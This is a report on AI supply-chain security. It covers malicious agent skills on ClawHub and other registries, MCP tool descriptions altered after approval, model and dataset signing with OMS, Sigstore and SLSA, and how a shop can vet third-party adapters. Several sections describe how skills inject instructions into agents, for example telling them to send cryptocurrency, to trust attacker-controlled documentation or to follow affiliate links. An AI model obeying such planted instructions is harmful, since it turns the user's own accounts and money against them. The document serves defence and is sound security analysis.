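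Finding no evidence of tampering means more if the search would probably have detected it. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that finding no unauthorised package was published doesn't show that the intruder lacked the access to publish one. To rule out changes to public models, Hugging Face would need to know what the stolen credentials allowed. If none of them could write to public repositories, and the agent had no other way to gain that access, it could not have changed the models.

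If some credentials did allow changes, the company would need a record of every write during the intrusion, stored where the agent could not edit it. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nearly 3,900 of them, on 12 July, involved the internal network and source control, the system that stores the company's own code. The activity in source control makes the records more important, because someone who can change the code that delivers files might alter a download without altering the stored model.

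The recorded activity began on 9 July, so the most direct evidence would come from comparing the public files with earlier hashes from an offline backup. The company would also have to check for unexpected commits, since the intruder could have uploaded an altered file as a new version.

Outside researchers at HiddenLayer studied the repositories that the agent left publicly visible but didn't run anything from them. Their analysis helps explain the attack but can't show that millions of other repositories are unchanged.

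The shop can check its base model in a few minutes. If it recorded the model's hash in June, it can download the same version again and compare the hashes. A match shows that the shop is getting the same file as before the intrusion. If the shop first downloaded the model in August, it has no earlier hash and needs one from the model's maker, through a channel other than Hugging Face.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

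On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware. He said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but announced no specific changes to scanning, warnings or removals.

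The hub also faces questions about models that help people attack others. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the hub hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose publishers had removed the safety training or advertised them as uncensored. By November it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many similar ones remained. Such models aren't necessarily dangerous to the people who download them, but all five malicious GGUF models claimed to be uncensored. People who want an uncensored version of a model often have to get it from a stranger because the original maker doesn't offer one.

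A model or dataset hub could in principle avoid much of this danger by accepting only formats that contain no code. A plugin registry doesn't have that option, because a plugin is only useful if it runs code or gives the model instructions.

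## How do plugin and skill registries decide what to list, and how well does it work?

Most plugin registries let almost anyone publish, and rely on automated scans and user reports to find malicious plugins. This works fairly well against known malware, but poorly against plugins whose files look harmless and direct the model or its user to harmful content hosted elsewhere.

### Why a plugin is riskier than a library

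When the shop installs an agent skill, the model reads the skill's documentation and acts on it. The main file, usually called SKILL.md, tells the model in plain language what to do. Agents give these instructions roughly the same authority as a user's own request, according to The Hacker News (2026). With an ordinary software library, such as one that formats dates, only the code can do anything, because the documentation is for people.

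A skill also gets the agent's access. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, so the attacker doesn't need to find a software flaw. If the shop's refund plugin included an instruction to approve every refund under €50 without checking the order, the shop would lose money even if the plugin's code had no flaws.

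A plugin can do harm through its code, its instructions to the model, or content it fetches after installation. Koi (2026), a security company, found harmful code in skills, including a weather skill that sent the agent's stored keys to an outsider. Another searched a betting market as promised, but a line deep inside its working code gave an attacker control of the computer.

Unit 42 found a harmful skill whose instructions told agents to pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new token at its lowest price before the agents got any.

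In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated the danger of fetched content with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page using Google's Stitch tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the skill's file. The file told the agent to read the tool's online documentation, treat it as correct, install whatever was missing and not bother the user with the details. These are sensible instructions for a new tool, but the link led to a look-alike site that AIR controlled, and AIR changed the page after the skill had passed its checks.

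The skill reached about 26,000 agents by AIR's own count, and every scanner the company tried marked it safe, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The attack collected only email addresses. The skill also looked reputable because AIR had added it to a collection of 156 skills that, as a whole, had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes.

### ClawHub's first month

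The best-documented registry is ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. ClawHub opened in January 2026. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, according to The Hacker News.

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, with one account uploading 354 of them. The next day, Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub (about 12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

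The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation with a "prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program first. The helper stole passwords, files and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive so that antivirus programs couldn't scan it. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command to install it. The skills were disguised as things people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 29 variations on the name ClawHub.

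OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting users report skills. ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. Reporting helps only after someone recognises the problem, and four fake accounts could presumably have hidden a competitor's honest skill.

By 5 February, Antiy CERT had found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history. Twelve accounts had uploaded them, and two of those accounts had uploaded 1,067. If ClawHub had limited new accounts to ten skills each, those 12 accounts could have published only 74 of the packages, although the attackers might have opened more accounts.

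### Why the counts disagree

Koi counted the malicious skills on ClawHub at one moment, while Antiy CERT also counted packages that ClawHub had already removed. The counts also depend on the date. By 16 February, when Koi updated its report, its count had more than doubled to 824, but the malicious share had fallen to about 8% because ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills.

Researchers also count different things. The security company Lakera audited 4,310 skills, studied 221 in depth, and tied 44 to ClawHavoc. TechInformed reports that another company, Snyk, found 283 skills with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys. A careless developer can introduce such flaws by accident.

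*ClawdPwned*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, identified 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious, a much lower number than Koi's. It assessed the skills against a standard list from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. One of the 49 collected full credit card details and made purchases by itself, another ran several Reddit accounts to manipulate votes, and a third planted an attacker's text in the agent's memory.

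The study also reports how common each type of harm was, with disclosure of sensitive information at 92.4%, excessive agency (such as unauthorised payments) at 90.5%, and fetching and running outside programs at 69.6%. These can't be shares of the 49 skills, because 45 out of 49 is 91.8% and 46 out of 49 is 93.9%. They may be shares of individual findings, in which case they show which harms were typical but not how many skills caused them.

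| Source | What it searched | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 listed skills | Malicious skills | 341 |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | All past uploads | Malicious packages | 1,184 |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 listed skills | Malicious skills | 824 |
| Lakera | 4,310 skills, 221 of them in depth | Skills tied to ClawHavoc | 44 |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | Skills with critical flaws that exposed credentials | 283 |
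| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills | Likely malicious skills | 49 |

Scanners give different results even on identical files. In June, OpenClaw published the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware, a second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code, and Nvidia's SkillSpector looks for risks such as hidden instructions and unnecessary powers. OpenClaw's own system, ClawScan, weighs the three results to reach a final verdict, and it classified 206 skills as malicious.

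| Scanner | Skills flagged, out of 67,453 | Flagged among the 206 "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 (73%) |
| Code patterns | 4,434 (6.6%) | Not reported |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 (7%) |

All three scanners flagged only 468 of the same skills. OpenClaw measured the agreement between each pair with this formula:

agreement = (skills both flagged) / (skills either flagged)

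For VirusTotal and SkillSpector, this is 3,286 / (5,225 + 32,856 − 3,286) = 3,286 / 34,795, or about 9%. No pair exceeded 10.4%.

The same collection could therefore be reported as containing 206, 5,225 or 32,856 dangerous skills. OpenClaw argues that each scanner measures a different risk, which is plausible because a skill with broad powers may not be malicious. But SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills and only 7% of the malicious ones, so its flags were not evidence of malice. The 206 verdicts are not an independent standard for judging the scanners, because ClawScan received the scanners' results before producing them.

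### Scanning, and what got through

ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal in February. As OpenClaw described the process, ClawHub packed the files into an archive and used the archive's hash to check whether VirusTotal already had a verdict. If not, VirusTotal scanned the archive, and a language model summarised what the skill did. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a "benign" verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that plain-language instructions to do something harmful wouldn't match any virus signature.

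Attackers quickly moved the malware from the skills to outside websites. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills, from two accounts, with instructions to install a program from a website posing as OpenClaw's own. Scans of the skills found nothing because the malware was on the website. The site's hosting company had taken it down by 9 February.

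A skill's popularity, like a clean scan, was not a reliable sign that it was safe. In March, researchers at the company Silverfort found that anyone could raise a skill's download count on ClawHub by sending repeated requests to its server, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). They published a fake Outlook plugin and pushed it to the top of the rankings. When OpenClaw agents chose skills for themselves, they preferred those with the most downloads. If Tencent's figure of 247,693 installations for ClawHavoc relies on the same counter, it may be inflated.

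Tencent scanned nearly 50,000 skills in April and found one that had passed ClawHub's official checks even though it could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The skill downloaded data, decoded it in several steps and opened the result as a pickle file, which would run the attacker's code. Each action fitted the skill's description as a tool for recovering data. Its script was called "poc.py", often short for "proof of concept", so it may have been someone's test.

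Unit 42 then reported five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One was the cryptocurrency scheme described above. The others were:

- Two assistants for stock traders, published on 17 May, which led to a password stealer. They used almost the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, yet one had a "Pass" and the other had no verdict.
- A skill called omnicogg, whose documentation began with a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal reported it clean.
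- A financial adviser called money-radar, which fetched a list of about 60 products and told the agent always to use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time.

ClawHub still offered omnicogg about two months after JFrog publicly described it in March. Unit 42's count of five skills is a minimum, because it doesn't say how many it examined. Unit 42's parent company also sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi. Still, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

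### ClawHub's rules now

Since June, ClawHub has checked each new version before listing it. OpenClaw tells publishers that users can't install a new release until the automated checks finish. Every skill also gets a "Skill Card" that states who published it, what it can do and what ClawScan found. ClawHub checks this information itself instead of copying the publisher's description.

By late November, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub was also using A.I.G, the Tencent scanner that had caught the pickle skill. Neither A.I.G nor SkillSpector can block a skill by itself. The final status is one of these:

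| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | No visible issue above low risk |
| Review | The user should read the findings first |
| Warn | A serious concern or warning sign |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending or Error | The audit hasn't finished, or it failed |

ClawHub gives a separate risk level for how much power a skill has. For example, a legitimate tool that publishes articles from the user's account may get "Review" and "Medium". OpenClaw leaves low-confidence findings off the public page, which reduces false alarms but may hide an early sign of trouble. OpenClaw states that a "Pass" does not guarantee that a skill is safe.

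Other rules respond to particular attacks. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans disguised installation commands, undisclosed requirements for passwords or keys, bulk publishing of near-identical skills, and inflated download counts. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lets staff ban accounts and hide a publisher's listings while they investigate.

ClawHub also tightened its rules on names. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes a loophole that let publishers use the name of an organisation they didn't belong to. A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, reports that Manifold Security found 23 such listings under OpenClaw's or ClawHub's name. There was no evidence of malicious code in them, and ClawHub removed them by 19 June. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub*, only the account that owns the name @openclaw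 can publish a plugin called @openclaw/something.

These rules don't apply to other registries, and attackers can move a skill from one registry to another. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July, in which an attacker published "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents. In late November, one of these copies was still available on another registry, skills.sh, with three audits, all marked "PASS".

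### How the official MCP registry works

The shop's refund plugin might be an MCP server instead of a skill. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, does much less than ClawHub. It lists servers publicly but hosts none of their code. Each entry gives a server's name, version, description and location, which may be a package on a registry such as npm or PyPI, or the web address of a server that the publisher runs.

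The registry mainly checks that publishers control the name they publish under. To publish io.github.alice/refunds, a publisher has to log in to GitHub as alice. To publish com.example/refunds, they have to prove they control example.com by placing a public key in the domain's settings or on its website. If the entry points to a package, that package must contain the same server name, which stops Alice from listing somebody else's package as her own.

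A checked name, like a "verified" badge on Hugging Face, doesn't mean the server is safe. AIR's look-alike Stitch site used a real domain that AIR controlled, so AIR could have used it to pass this kind of check.

The MCP registry leaves code scanning to npm, PyPI and the other package registries. It leaves ratings, further scans and selection to the downstream catalogues that copy its list. A company that installs directly from the official list misses any checks the catalogues add. If it uses a catalogue instead, it has to find out what that catalogue checks, because an entry that was only copied can look just as official as one that was reviewed.

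### When a tool changes after approval

Each server version's entry in the MCP registry cannot change after publication, but the entry doesn't contain the tool descriptions that the model reads. The server sends those when the assistant connects, along with each tool's name and expected inputs, and it can announce a new list of tools later.

Suppose the shop approves a tool called issue_refund with the description "Refunds an order after the customer returns the item." A month later, the server sends a different description: "Refunds an order when the customer asks." The tool's name, inputs and registry entry are the same, but the model may now refund customers who have returned nothing. Security researchers call this kind of change a rug pull. The program that connects the model to the server determines whether anyone at the shop is asked to approve the tool again.

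The shop can detect the change the same way it would detect a change in its dialogues, by hashing the full list of tools in canonical form at approval and again on every connection. If the hashes differ, its software blocks the server. The hash also has to cover the descriptions of the tools' inputs, since the model reads those too.

Two changes can still get past this check. The publisher of a remote server can change its code without changing the descriptions, so that issue_refund also copies customers' addresses to someone else. The server can also put instructions in its answers. For example, its reply to an order lookup might include an instruction to issue a refund. If the server is a package on the shop's own computer, pinning the version keeps its code and usually its descriptions from changing, but whatever it fetches from elsewhere can still change.

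### A reviewed store

Some AI companies choose what to list. OpenAI began accepting apps from outside developers for ChatGPT's app directory in December 2025. These apps are MCP servers with some additions. Under the rules at that time, developers had to verify their identity and OpenAI reviewed each app before listing it. After listing an app, OpenAI locked its tool names, inputs and descriptions, and the developer had to submit any change to them for another review.

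| | ClawHub | Official MCP registry | ChatGPT app directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before listing | Automated scans | Control of the name | Identity check and review by OpenAI |
| Where the code is | In the listed package | On a package registry or the publisher's server | On the developer's server |
| If a tool's description changes | A new version gets a new scan | The registry doesn't see it | It needs another review |

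OpenAI's rule would have stopped the change to issue_refund. But the app runs on its developer's server, so reviewers can test how it behaves but can't be sure its code stays the same. Review also takes longer than an automated scan and lets one company decide what its users can install. The shop's assistant would also have to run in ChatGPT, which can't use the shop's own fine-tuned open model.

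Human reviewers can also miss problems. AIR's skill entered the popular collection through a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can inspect before accepting it. To notice the problem, they would have had to know the address of Google's real Stitch site.

### Which control would have stopped which attack

No single control would have stopped all of these attacks:

| Control | Would probably have stopped | Would have missed |
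|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | The 23 listings under OpenClaw's and ClawHub's names | ClawHavoc, whose publishers mostly used names of their own |
| Review before listing | Most of ClawHavoc, which repeated the same false prerequisite | AIR's skill |
| Automated scanning | ClawHavoc skills with an encoded command in the text | The 40 skills that linked to a fake website |
| Declared permissions, if the agent enforces them | The weather skill that read the agent's keys | money-radar, which needed the web for its stated job |
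| Immutable versions, if users pin them | Honest-looking skills that turned malicious in an update | AIR's skill, which never changed |
| Delayed release | The ClawHavoc uploads of 31 January | omnicogg, which stayed up long after its exposure |
| Removal from installed copies | Further harm from fake "improved" skills | Theft that had already happened |

Declared permissions have no effect unless the agent enforces them. Lakera found that OpenClaw skills ran with all of the user's permissions and without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. A weather skill could therefore declare that it needed only a weather website and still read the file of keys. *ClawdPwned* recommends permission lists and a confirmation step for each risky action. The confirmation step would also have helped against the skill that made its own purchases, because its stated purpose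 was to buy things and a permission list would have had to allow that.

Immutable versions matter because attackers can add malicious code to a skill after publishing it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Someone who had reviewed and pinned the original copy would not have received the added code. A format that OpenClaw offers for packaging agents requires an exact version number for every plugin, so an update can't arrive unnoticed. However, pinning also prevents security fixes from arriving automatically.

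With delayed release, users wait some days before installing anything new, so that others have time to find problems. A one-week wait would have worked against most of the skills uploaded on 31 January, because Koi exposed the campaign the next day and OpenClaw reported removing the skills it knew of by 3 February. But if everyone waits, the delay helps only if scanners or researchers examine new skills in the meantime. It also doesn't help if the publisher changes an outside page after the week is over, as AIR did.

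Removal is the weakest control in practice. According to OpenSourceMalware, malicious skills that ClawHub deleted in February remained in its public copy on GitHub, which many people downloaded from. The account behind the fake "improved" skills no longer exists, but on 26 November AIR counted 487 public repositories with the same malware, 413 of them forks (copies). Another 20 belonged to a real developer whose access token the attacker had stolen, so the publisher's identity looked genuine.

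To protect people who have already installed a bad skill, a registry has to warn them or disable their copies. Koi offers a tool that compares installed skills with its list of known malicious ones. But deleting a skill may not remove what it installed. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attacker after the user removed the skill. For the fake "improved" skills, AIR recommends erasing the whole computer and replacing every password and key that was on it.

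## What does a signature on a dataset, adapter or plugin prove?

A valid signature proves that a particular key or account approved exactly these files. This protects the shop if someone alters the Spanish adapter after its maker publishes it. It offers much less protection if someone steals the maker's account, and none if the maker built in a backdoor.

### From file hashes to a signed manifest

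The main signing standard for AI components is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the tool in April. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format separately from the tool, so that other programs could use it too.

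To sign the Spanish adapter, the tool hashes every file in its folder and lists the results in a manifest:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| adapter_model.safetensors | 4f9a… |
| adapter_config.json | b712… |
| README.md | 09ce… |

The tool then puts the manifest into a standard statement, signs the statement and saves it as a separate file. The adapter's own files don't change.

To verify the adapter, the shop's program checks who signed the statement and whether the signature is valid. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The shop has to tell the program which signer to expect, since anyone can produce a valid signature of their own.

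The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one manifest for the whole component instead of a signature for each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration file, and both signatures would still be valid.

### Short-lived certificates and a public log

OMS supports ordinary signing keys, but its developers recommend Sigstore, which works through an online login:

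1. The adapter's maker logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public one, with proof of the login.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to the maker's email address, typically for ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and records the signature in a public, append-only log.

After that, the maker no longer needs the secret key. The shop can verify the signature long after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the maker signed while the certificate was valid. A company can also give its training system an identity, so the system signs each model as soon as training ends.

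An insider who can use a company's signing identity can still sign a new model as the company's own. The log only makes the signature visible, so the tool's PyPI page, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they didn't expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates this protection when it claims that the log stops a dishonest employee from passing off new models as the company's.

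Meiklejohn and colleagues think detecting such misuse is a realistic goal, but preventing it may be impossible. They compare models with the certificates that identify websites. After attackers broke into the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011, engineers created public logs so that website owners could find certificates issued in their names without permission. A log of model signatures also lets customers check that they received the same version as everyone else, which would help against a registry employee who sends one customer a malicious file.

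They also answer the objection that signing takes too long. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds. The 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, almost all of it for hashing. They answer the objection that the tools are too immature by saying that model hubs can add signing first, without waiting for changes to training software.

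### What happens when the adapter changes

Here is how the check works out for the Spanish adapter in several situations:

| What the shop downloads | Result |
|---|---|
| The adapter with one byte of its weights changed | Fails, because a hash differs |
| Changed weights and a manifest edited to match | Fails, because the signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Changed weights and a new manifest signed by the intruder | Fails if the shop checks who signed it |
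| The original files plus an unlisted one | Should fail |
| Changed weights with the signature deleted | Fails only if the shop requires a signature |
| An older version with a known flaw | Passes, unless the shop asks for a particular version |
| A backdoored adapter signed by its real maker | Passes |

A program that checks only the files listed in the manifest will miss any file added to the folder, such as a malicious chat template that another program loads automatically. The verifier also has to look for files that aren't on the list.

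IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide to verifying its Granite models, tells users to check that nobody has added, removed or changed any files. The command it gives ignores two items that the version control system Git creates. Each exception gives an attacker somewhere to put an unlisted file, so there should be few exceptions.

Signing only the weights leaves a similar gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relies on changes to templates, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that people rarely do this on open model hubs.

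The older version passes because its maker signed it. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls the storage can also substitute a different model from the same publisher. The shop should therefore check the name and version as well as the signer.

The same method works for datasets and plugins because the OMS tool treats a model as a folder of files. In *Signing the Future* (2026), a July podcast from OpenSSF, project leader Mihai Maruseac said the group planned to extend signing to datasets and to the instruction files that agents use. *Sentry* (2025) already applies Sigstore's approach to datasets.

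A signature on the shop's 50,000 dialogues would show who approved the set, but not that the replies are good. A signature on a skill covers its files but not the web pages an agent reads when following them, so AIR's landing-page skill would have passed a signature check. If the refund plugin runs on its publisher's server, the shop has no files to check.

### What build provenance adds

A signature on the finished adapter doesn't show how its maker trained it. SLSA, a framework for protecting software from source to user, defines a separate signed record called build provenance. It identifies the system that made a file, the process the system followed and the inputs it used. For an adapter, the inputs would include the training program, the base model and the dataset, each with its hash.

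At SLSA's highest build level, the service that runs the job signs the record and keeps the signing key where the job can't access it, so the adapter's maker can't simply write a false record. But SLSA doesn't require the list of inputs to be complete, so a training job could download data that the record leaves out. The methods for verifying training described earlier address that problem, but they take far more resources.

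A provenance record is useful only if the shop knows what it should contain. According to *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), SLSA describes three ways to form such expectations. The publisher can state them, the source code can include them, or the user can trust the first version and compare later ones with it. If the first three versions of the Spanish adapter came from the same automated training system and the fourth came from someone's laptop, the shop should ask the adapter's maker why before installing the fourth. This comparison doesn't help if the first version was malicious.

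The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity for signing. Applied to the adapter, they look like this:

| Level | What the signed records cover | What the shop can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The adapter's files | Whether these are the files its maker released |
| 2. Linked signatures | Also the base model, dataset and other components it depends on | What the maker says the adapter came from |
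| 3. Structured claims and policy | Also training details, test results and compliance, in a form that software can read | Whether the maker's claims meet the shop's rules |

Even at level 3, these are claims by the signer. If one turns out to be false, customers know whom to stop trusting. Losing that trust would hurt IBM or Nvidia, but someone with a new account can abandon it and open another.

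### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Linked records become especially useful when someone discovers a bad dataset. Suppose the Spanish adapter's maker trained it on a public collection of dialogues, and the shop then merged the adapter into its base model. There would be three signed records:

| Step | Inputs | Result | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Public dialogues, base model | Spanish adapter | The maker's training system |
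| Merging | Spanish adapter, base model | Merged model | The shop's build system |
| Deployment | Merged model | Support assistant | The shop's deployment system |

If researchers report that the public dialogues are poisoned, the shop can search for the dialogues' hash and trace it through the adapter and merged model to the live assistant. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposes doing this with GUAC, an OpenSSF program that combines signatures, SLSA records and AI bills of materials (inventories of a system's components) into one searchable graph.

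The deployment record is the easiest for the shop to create. AWS's *SLSA v1.1 provenance on Deployment.artifact* gives an example record for a container image, with the file's hash, a link to its SLSA record, its signature and the system that built it. The training record is harder to get because it depends on the adapter's maker. If the maker signed only the adapter's files, the search for the public dialogues finds nothing, even though the assistant depends on them.

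Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that, before releasing the adapter, the maker publish a single value computed from the whole dataset, much like a Merkle root. The maker can later use this value to prove that a particular dialogue was or wasn't in the dataset, without revealing the others. The shop could ask about each known bad dialogue. The proof applies only to the dataset behind the published value, and a dishonest maker might have trained the adapter on a different one.

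Keeping these claims together is still a problem. According to OpenSSF, a model that has gone through many steps could come with tens of separate signature files, so the project wants to combine them into one. An early proposal gave each claim its own line in the file, but someone could then delete a line, perhaps one that recorded a failed safety test, without affecting the other signatures.

### Stolen accounts and lookalike names

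Sigstore removes the danger of a stolen long-term key, but it makes the adapter maker's login more valuable to attackers. An attacker who can log in as the maker can obtain a valid certificate and sign a malicious version. The real maker may find the signature in the log, but the shop could already have installed the adapter by then.

Automatic signing makes this attack easier. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, that signed each upload in the uploader's name. An attacker who stole an upload credential would get the signature without extra work. Such credentials do leak. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 exposed access tokens for Hugging Face.

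The prototype also relies on the hub to confirm who its users are, so a compromised hub could confirm a false login and sign a file in a publisher's name. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only if the publisher's identity comes from a source the hub doesn't control and the customer checks the signature.

Signatures don't prevent lookalike names either. An attacker can register a name that resembles the maker's and produce a valid signature under it. The shop will notice only if it knows the right name from another source, such as the maker's website. Maruseac mentions that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models but only one belongs to Meta.

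A signature from a well-known company can also prove less than it seems to. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "Signed" badge on the page for Meta's Llama 3.1 in NGC, Nvidia's model catalogue. Nvidia signs models just before it publishes them there, so the signature shows that this is the copy Nvidia released, not that Meta has confirmed it matches the original.

### Merged and quantised copies

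If the shop merges the Spanish adapter into its base model, the new file matches neither publisher's signature. The shop can check both signatures before merging, then sign the result itself and record what went into it. Fine-tuning also creates a file that needs a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some systems combine models and adapters at runtime. No signature then covers the combination, though each adapter may have a valid one.

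Quantised models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits, have the same problem on a much larger scale. The original developer signs the full-size weights, but someone else often makes the smaller copy that people run. Hugging Face reports that the individuals and small groups who make these copies now influence much of what typical users can run.

A signature from the person who made the copy doesn't solve this, because a dishonest person can sign a backdoored copy too. The shop would have to quantise the original itself and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Of these, 198 contained model files, and none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantisation reliably. For 148, the original weights and any calibration data appeared to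 be available, but nobody had recorded how the quantisation program was built.

The same program can give different results on different computers. For example, a compiler setting determines whether a × b − c is rounded once or twice. If results are rounded to three significant digits, 1.13 × 1.1 − 1.24 is 0.003 when the program rounds only at the end, but 0 when it first rounds 1.243 to 1.24. Such differences can change the quantised weights, and therefore the hash.

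Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven on standard x86 processors, but only with the right rounding setting, the exact precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, and the publisher's own calibration data. When they recomputed the calibration data for one model from the same text, 141 of the quantised model's 335 weight arrays differed.

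So publishers could make most of these copies checkable by recording a few more details. Until they do, the shop can quantise the signed original itself and sign the result. Neither approach would detect original weights that an attacker designed to misbehave only after quantisation.

### Who signs and who verifies

Several large publishers and hubs now sign models, but users often have to verify them on their own:

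| Publisher or hub | What it signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's NGC | Every model Nvidia has published there since March 2025 | The user, with a separate program |
| IBM | Granite models | The user, with a separate program |
| Kaggle | Uploads, through its upload library | Kaggle, and the user if they wish |
| Hugging Face | Nothing automatically, but publishers can sign their changes | Hugging Face, using the key registered to the publisher's account |

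Nvidia instructs users to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking them from Nvidia's service. An intruder who controlled the whole service could replace all three. A user who saved the certificate earlier, or got it another way, would notice the replacement.

The programs that load models don't yet do this checking for users. In the July 2026 podcast, Maruseac said that PyTorch and JAX, two widely used machine-learning libraries, might add automatic checks later. Ollama, which downloads models for people to run on their own computers, still needed them too. That month, Kliukovkin reported that companies serving models over a network also had to set up verification themselves. He has proposed building it into KServe, a widely used program for serving models. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that companies can install.

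The signing tool is still young. Its developers called the April 2025 release stable, but the package page for the October release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), classed it as alpha software. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that people may skip verification if signing tools are hard to use.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of popular models or adapters has an OMS signature. The closest figure is for an older method on Hugging Face, in which publishers sign their changes with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues, drawing partly on *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), report that fewer than 2% of models used it. They add that PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, dropped a similar option because few publishers used it and many of the signatures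 couldn't be verified.

Ordinary software offers a rough comparison. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of the 5.9 billion public Git commits it examined. Only about 200,000 of those signatures (0.02%) were in the group that includes Sigstore's.

Low adoption also makes a missing signature less informative. If an Nvidia model in NGC has no signature, something is probably wrong, because Nvidia signs everything it publishes there. Unsigned adapters are normal on Hugging Face, so an attacker could replace a signed adapter and delete its signature without most users noticing.

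## How should an organisation admit third-party components to production?

An organisation should put every third-party component through the same series of checks, keep its own copy of each one that passes, and allow its production systems to load only those copies. It should also limit what each component can access, because some attacks will get past the checks.

### From request to release

For the shop's Spanish adapter, the process could have eleven steps:

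| Step | Whom it stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request: an engineer names the adapter, its exact version and its purpose | An impostor with a look-alike name, if someone checks the maker's real name | A dishonest maker |
| 2. Quarantine: the files go to an isolated machine | An attacker whose files steal passwords when opened | An attacker who hid a backdoor in the weights |
| 3. Signature check | An intruder who swapped the files on the hub | A thief who can sign in as the maker |
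| 4. Scanning | An attacker who reuses known malware | An attacker with new malware, or one who hosts it elsewhere |
| 5. Format conversion | An attacker who hid code in a pickle file | An attacker who hid a backdoor in the weights |
| 6. Behavioural tests | A careless maker, or an attacker whose backdoor affects ordinary requests | An attacker whose trigger nobody tries |
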